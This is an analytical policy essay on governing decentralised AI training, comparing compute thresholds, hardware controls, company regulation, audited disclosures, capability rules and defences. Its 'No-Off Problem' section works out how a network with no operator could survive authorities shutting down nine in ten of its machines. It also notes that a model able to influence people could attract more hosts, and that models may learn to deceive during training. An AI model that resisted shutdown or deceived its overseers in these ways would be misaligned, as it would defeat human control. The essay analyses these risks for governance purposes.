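In 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* made the case for waiting. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute governance, argued that spreading training over more buildings barely changes who can afford it. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing for a leading model, even counting all their sites. A government can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of computing. Anyone building in secret would need sites too large to hide, and construction crews would have to lay fibre between them.

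Kryś and colleagues expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead, because they can quickly adopt any improvement that helps small networks. The expense of fast memory, which often accounts for nearly half the cost of the best chips, also favours whoever has the most money. Computing power is unevenly spread between countries too. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one.

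This argument is strong for the most advanced models but weaker for fixed limits. Low-communication training makes new fibre unnecessary, and far more than a dozen organisations could afford Rahman's hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning could make small sites more useful. Waiting has a drawback too, because every chip sold before a registry exists is harder to trace later.

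Changing little makes sense if only the most advanced models are dangerous and decentralised training runs keep growing as slowly as they did in 2026. There would be good reason to do more if a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP were proven capable of helping someone cause mass casualties, or if a hidden run were discovered.

### Abandoning compute thresholds

In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, autumn 2024), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, argues that compute thresholds will fail wherever legislators set them. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers start-ups, and legislators have to raise it. But training also gets more efficient, so a higher threshold exempts models as capable as the ones that first caused concern. By Ball's figures, models with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4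 on important tests within 18 months of its release, although GPT-4 was more than 200 times larger.

Ball thinks fragmented training makes this worse. If cloud companies must check only customers above a published threshold, an evader knows what to stay below. Ball does not expect leading companies to evade the rule this way, but thinks someone else might. He compares strict control of AI to the "War on Drugs", in which governments drove an activity into hiding and ended up with less control over it. He would rather governments treated AI as a fact about the world and built institutions to cope with it, partly by using AI themselves.

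A threshold used alone does face this dilemma. But a revenue test like SB 53's spares small firms, and adding up each customer's orders across providers addresses much of the objection to cloud checks. The drug comparison is weaker, since people can grow cannabis almost anywhere but only a few factories can make advanced chips. Ball himself calls thresholds a reasonable way to identify the models that the largest companies will train over the next couple of years.

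Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) that AI is simply a set of uses of computing, so governing it would also mean controlling data, chip production, networks, cloud companies and software. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) applies this argument to a global pause, which every government and computer company would have to obey. It says rival states would not trust one another enough to stop or to open their hardware to inspection, and nobody could force a powerful government to comply. The group once promoted an international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found it easier to work out what such a body should do than to get rivals to commit to it.

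Mueller's claim about scope is too broad for today's hardware. Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What Role Can Compute Play in AI Governance* estimates that about one in 400,000 chips produced is at issue. But his claim becomes more accurate each time a compute limit falls, because a lower limit covers more ordinary machines. His political objection is harder to answer, though it applies far more to treaties between rivals than to a reporting law in one country.

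Dropping thresholds would be sensible if training compute stopped predicting what models can do, or if gaming cards became good enough to train dangerous models. Until then, a government that dropped its threshold would need another way to decide which developers to examine.

### Tightening control of hardware

MIRI accepts that fragmented training weakens current rules and concludes that governments should watch hardware more closely. Rahman argues that the measures he recommends, including chip registries and surprise inspections, would together make such training possible to monitor again. Few developers would pay extra to spread out a run today, but he expects some to reconsider if regulation becomes an obstacle. He therefore wants the countermeasures in place before strict limits give developers a reason to evade them. Anyone who shares MIRI's expectation that superhuman AI would cause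 human extinction has strong reason to accept even intrusive monitoring.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists harms that such governance could cause. Large AI companies might shape the rules to keep out competitors, and governments might use them to suppress academic or open-source research. Countries that import chips would depend on the few that make them. One study it cites found that lowering thresholds far enough to stop attacks with very small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects. Another found that overly strict export controls can backfire by pushing a rival to develop its own chips.

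The last point matters because hardware controls depend on a few manufacturers, chiefly TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Ansari warns that this concentration may fade before engineers have finished the strongest mechanisms, which would leave governments with no way to make chipmakers use them.

The burden that tighter controls place on the public depends largely on their scope, since registering data-centre chips is far less intrusive than searching homes for gaming cards. Tighter controls are more worthwhile if models trained with 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP prove dangerous, chip production stays concentrated and the major powers agree to take part. They are much less worthwhile if people become able to train dangerous models on hardware they already own.

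### The case for decentralised training

Stricter hardware rules would also restrict volunteer networks, which supporters regard as a public good. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power to a few AI companies. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, gives the example of AI tutors. If most students learned from a handful of models, the companies behind them would influence how a generation thinks about questions such as whether oligopolies are bad. Outsiders could not examine those models' training data, but the data and methods would be public in the open networks Long proposes. Small countries could contribute chips and gain a say in a model they could not afford alone.

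Decentralised training might also let developers use data that its owners will not hand over. Kryś and colleagues mention conversations, CCTV recordings and data from cars. In some designs the data stays where it is and only model updates are sent, which would also help countries that do not want their data to go abroad. *SoK* (2024), a review of blockchain-based AI, notes that when one operator trains on everyone's data, it can see all of it, which is a particular problem for health records. The whole run can also halt if the operator's central server fails.

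The evidence on access is mixed. Covenant-72B's hardware requirements ruled out nearly everyone. Owners of consumer graphics cards could join Pluralis-8B, but that run produced only a small model. Long works for Pluralis and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

Most of these benefits are also possible in a network that has an operator. For example, a group of hospitals could train a model on their own records under a coordinator that answers to a regulator. Requiring a registered representative would place little burden on such a project and would mainly affect people who want a network that no authority can stop.

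### Networks that nobody can switch off

Long calls the difficulty of stopping such a network the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the main risk of his proposal. A company can cut the power to its servers if a model turns out to be dangerous. In a network with no operator, the model keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold it, so nearly all the participants would have to leave at about the same time to stop it.

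A rough calculation shows how much would have to go. Suppose 330 machines, as many as took part in Pluralis-8B, hold a model in seven stages, with about 47 machines storing each stage. If authorities shut down nine in ten at random, the chance that at least one copy of every stage survives is:

(1 − 0.9⁴⁷)⁷ ≈ 95%

The remaining machines would be slow and further training would suffer, but they would still have a complete model.

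Paying participants a share of what the model earns makes the problem worse, because those who leave lose income and newcomers have a reason to replace them. Long adds that a model capable of influencing people could attract more machines to the network, even without awareness or goals of its own.

In an emergency, authorities might join the network and ruin the training with deliberately bad contributions. Long thinks this could work where a network relies on occasional checks and fines, though it would be expensive. If the network could easily verify every contribution, the only option left might be to physically disrupt its communications. Better checking therefore makes sabotage harder, whether by vandals attacking an honest network or by authorities trying to stop a dangerous one.

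Publishing a model's parameters creates a milder version of the problem. Kryś and colleagues point out that anyone can copy an open model, but running it at scale still takes specialised chips, usually housed in big clusters where authorities can intervene. A true peer-to-peer network could remove that chance to intervene too. Until such networks exist, regulators can still make rules for coordinators.

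### Regulating companies

If training runs are hard to count, a law could instead regulate the companies that carry them out. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year or plans to do so in the current one. California's SB 27 uses a similar test.

They compare AI developers to banks. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a sound financial product risky, whereas a medicine does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Similarly, a thief could steal an AI company's most valuable algorithm, or an employee could sabotage its safety systems, and a rule about individual models would address neither problem.

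Ball and Ramakrishnan also think training compute will become harder to define. Legislators would have to decide whether to count failed runs and how to treat models that keep learning after release. If an AI system discovers a much more efficient training method, legislators would also have to decide whether a small model trained with that method should face the same rules as the system that found it. States could answer these questions differently.

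As with SB 27, a large company would gain nothing by splitting up a training run, but a small hidden project would escape oversight. Lowering the threshold enough to cover such a project would burden many start-ups without revealing which developers were hiding their training.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a way to encourage companies to come forward. Private bodies overseen by the government would certify developers that opt in, and those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This might appeal to a cautious start-up, but a project trying to stay secret would have little reason to opt in.

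Company rules are the best choice if most of the danger comes from a few developers that spend heavily. A serious incident caused by a small or unknown developer would show that these rules are not enough.

### Audited compute disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed a way to check what large companies do with their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe four steps:

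1. The company logs every job, including who ran it, which chips it used and for how long. For research jobs, it also records the code and data.
2. It converts the different chips into one unit and separates work that makes AI more capable from everything else. It also estimates how much computing sat idle.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it says do not improve capabilities.
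4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In their example, research to make AI more capable takes 64% of the company's compute and serving customers takes 19%. A law could then limit the research share. In a companion post, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They think a year would probably not be enough and want governments to use it to prepare stronger measures.

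Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that auditors have to establish that the chips they can see are doing what the company says, and that the company has no chips they can't see. Undeclared training sites pose the same problem as these hidden chips. For example, SB 27 would stop the largest developers from using a new model to automate their own research for a set period after the model's last update, but a company could break that rule on computers that never appeared in its logs.

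Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method could not withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat. They think extra safeguards could help auditors limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's compute, the error for a company with a million H100-equivalents would be 60,000, enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about five days at 40% utilisation. Disclosures are therefore better suited to limiting a company's overall research effort than to ruling out one forbidden run.

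Logs kept for auditors provide no direct evidence about a developer that keeps none. They could help indirectly by letting investigators set aside chips that known companies had already accounted for, but millions of other chips would remain.

### Testing capabilities and controlling deployment

A capability rule would cover any model that could do something sufficiently dangerous, however little compute was used to train it. Such a rule would work well for volunteer networks that publish their models, since a regulator could download and test the models without tracing the chips that trained them.

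Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that experts disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them, and that these properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. A developer whose legal duties begin when it finds a dangerous ability also has a reason not to look for one. Government testers would reduce that problem, but they may not get a secretly trained model to test until somebody sells, leaks or uses it.

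Rules on deployment would apply when a developer offers a model or a customer uses it. Serving millions of people takes many chips, so a law could require cloud companies to ask where a model came from before hosting it. That might expose a developer who trained a model in secret and wanted to sell access to it, but not one who used the model privately for fraud or cyberattacks.

Capability and deployment rules can also apply very broadly. Under a Texas bill that Ball and Ramakrishnan examine, a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. They add that users can rarely detect whether a model learned to deceive in training. These rules will work better if testing becomes reliable and most of the dangerous models are released to the public. They will do little about models kept inside the organisation that trained them.

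### Accepting some escapes and investing in defences

Some models will probably escape all these rules, so governments could also make society harder to harm. Kryś and colleagues call for more research on such resilience but propose no specific defences. Examples might include fixing software flaws faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Kryś and colleagues would judge decentralised AI by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the leading models and defences are good enough.

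The argument depends on how much warning defenders get. Suppose a leading model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP shows a dangerous ability, and hidden developers can manage 10²⁵. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of g each year, hidden developers can match it after:

t = ln(10²⁷ / 10²⁵) / ln(g)

If g is 3, that takes 4.2 years, and if g is 10, it takes two. If each year efficiency improves threefold and hidden runs grow fivefold, the wait is 1.7 years. Losses from spreading out the run would add to the delay, but if someone stole or published the leading model, there would be no delay.

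During that time, defenders could use the leading models to find and repair weaknesses. This works better for some threats than others. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best. If MIRI is right that humans could not control a superhuman AI, a few years' warning would help only if researchers used the time to learn how to control one.

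Investing in defences would make more sense if hidden models lag far behind leading ones, or if trials show that the defences work. Prevention would be more valuable if the lag is short, especially for threats that nobody knows how to stop.

### How the choices fit the four cases

| Choice | Known company with several sites | Customer using several clouds | Volunteer network | Undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
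| Change little | Works if the company reports honestly | Leaves each provider with part of the picture | Tolerable while runs stay small | Relies on high costs to deter |
| Drop thresholds | Needs another trigger for duties | Removes the reason to add up orders | Frees organisers from the rules | Leaves no compute limit to enforce |
| Tighten hardware control | Confirms what the company declares | Adds little without customer records | Can reach data-centre chips but hardly any home computers | Gives the best chance of discovery |
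| Company rules and disclosures | Best fit | Works for large, known customers | Often has no company to regulate | Misses them |
| Capability and deployment rules | Works with access to the model | Works if the customer offers the model | Works for published models | Works only once the model surfaces |
| Defences | Limit harm from mistakes or theft | Limit harm if checks fail | Limit harm if nobody can stop the model | The only protection if nobody finds the sites |

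A known company is the easiest case because several choices work and reinforce one another. When a customer splits a training run among cloud providers, the most useful step is to share records the providers already hold. This requires a modest change to the first choice and no new surveillance of the public.

Volunteer networks need different treatment depending on whether they have a coordinator. If there is one, registering the network and testing its published model would preserve most of the benefits that supporters want. If a large network began operating without one, the case for controlling data-centre chips would strengthen, because such controls might be the only way left to limit the network's size.

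For undeclared sites, the choice is mainly between hardware control and defences. Hardware control is the better investment against runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Runs of 10²⁵ FLOP are much more likely to go undetected, so a government that considers the resulting models dangerous should pay for defences even if it also builds a registry.
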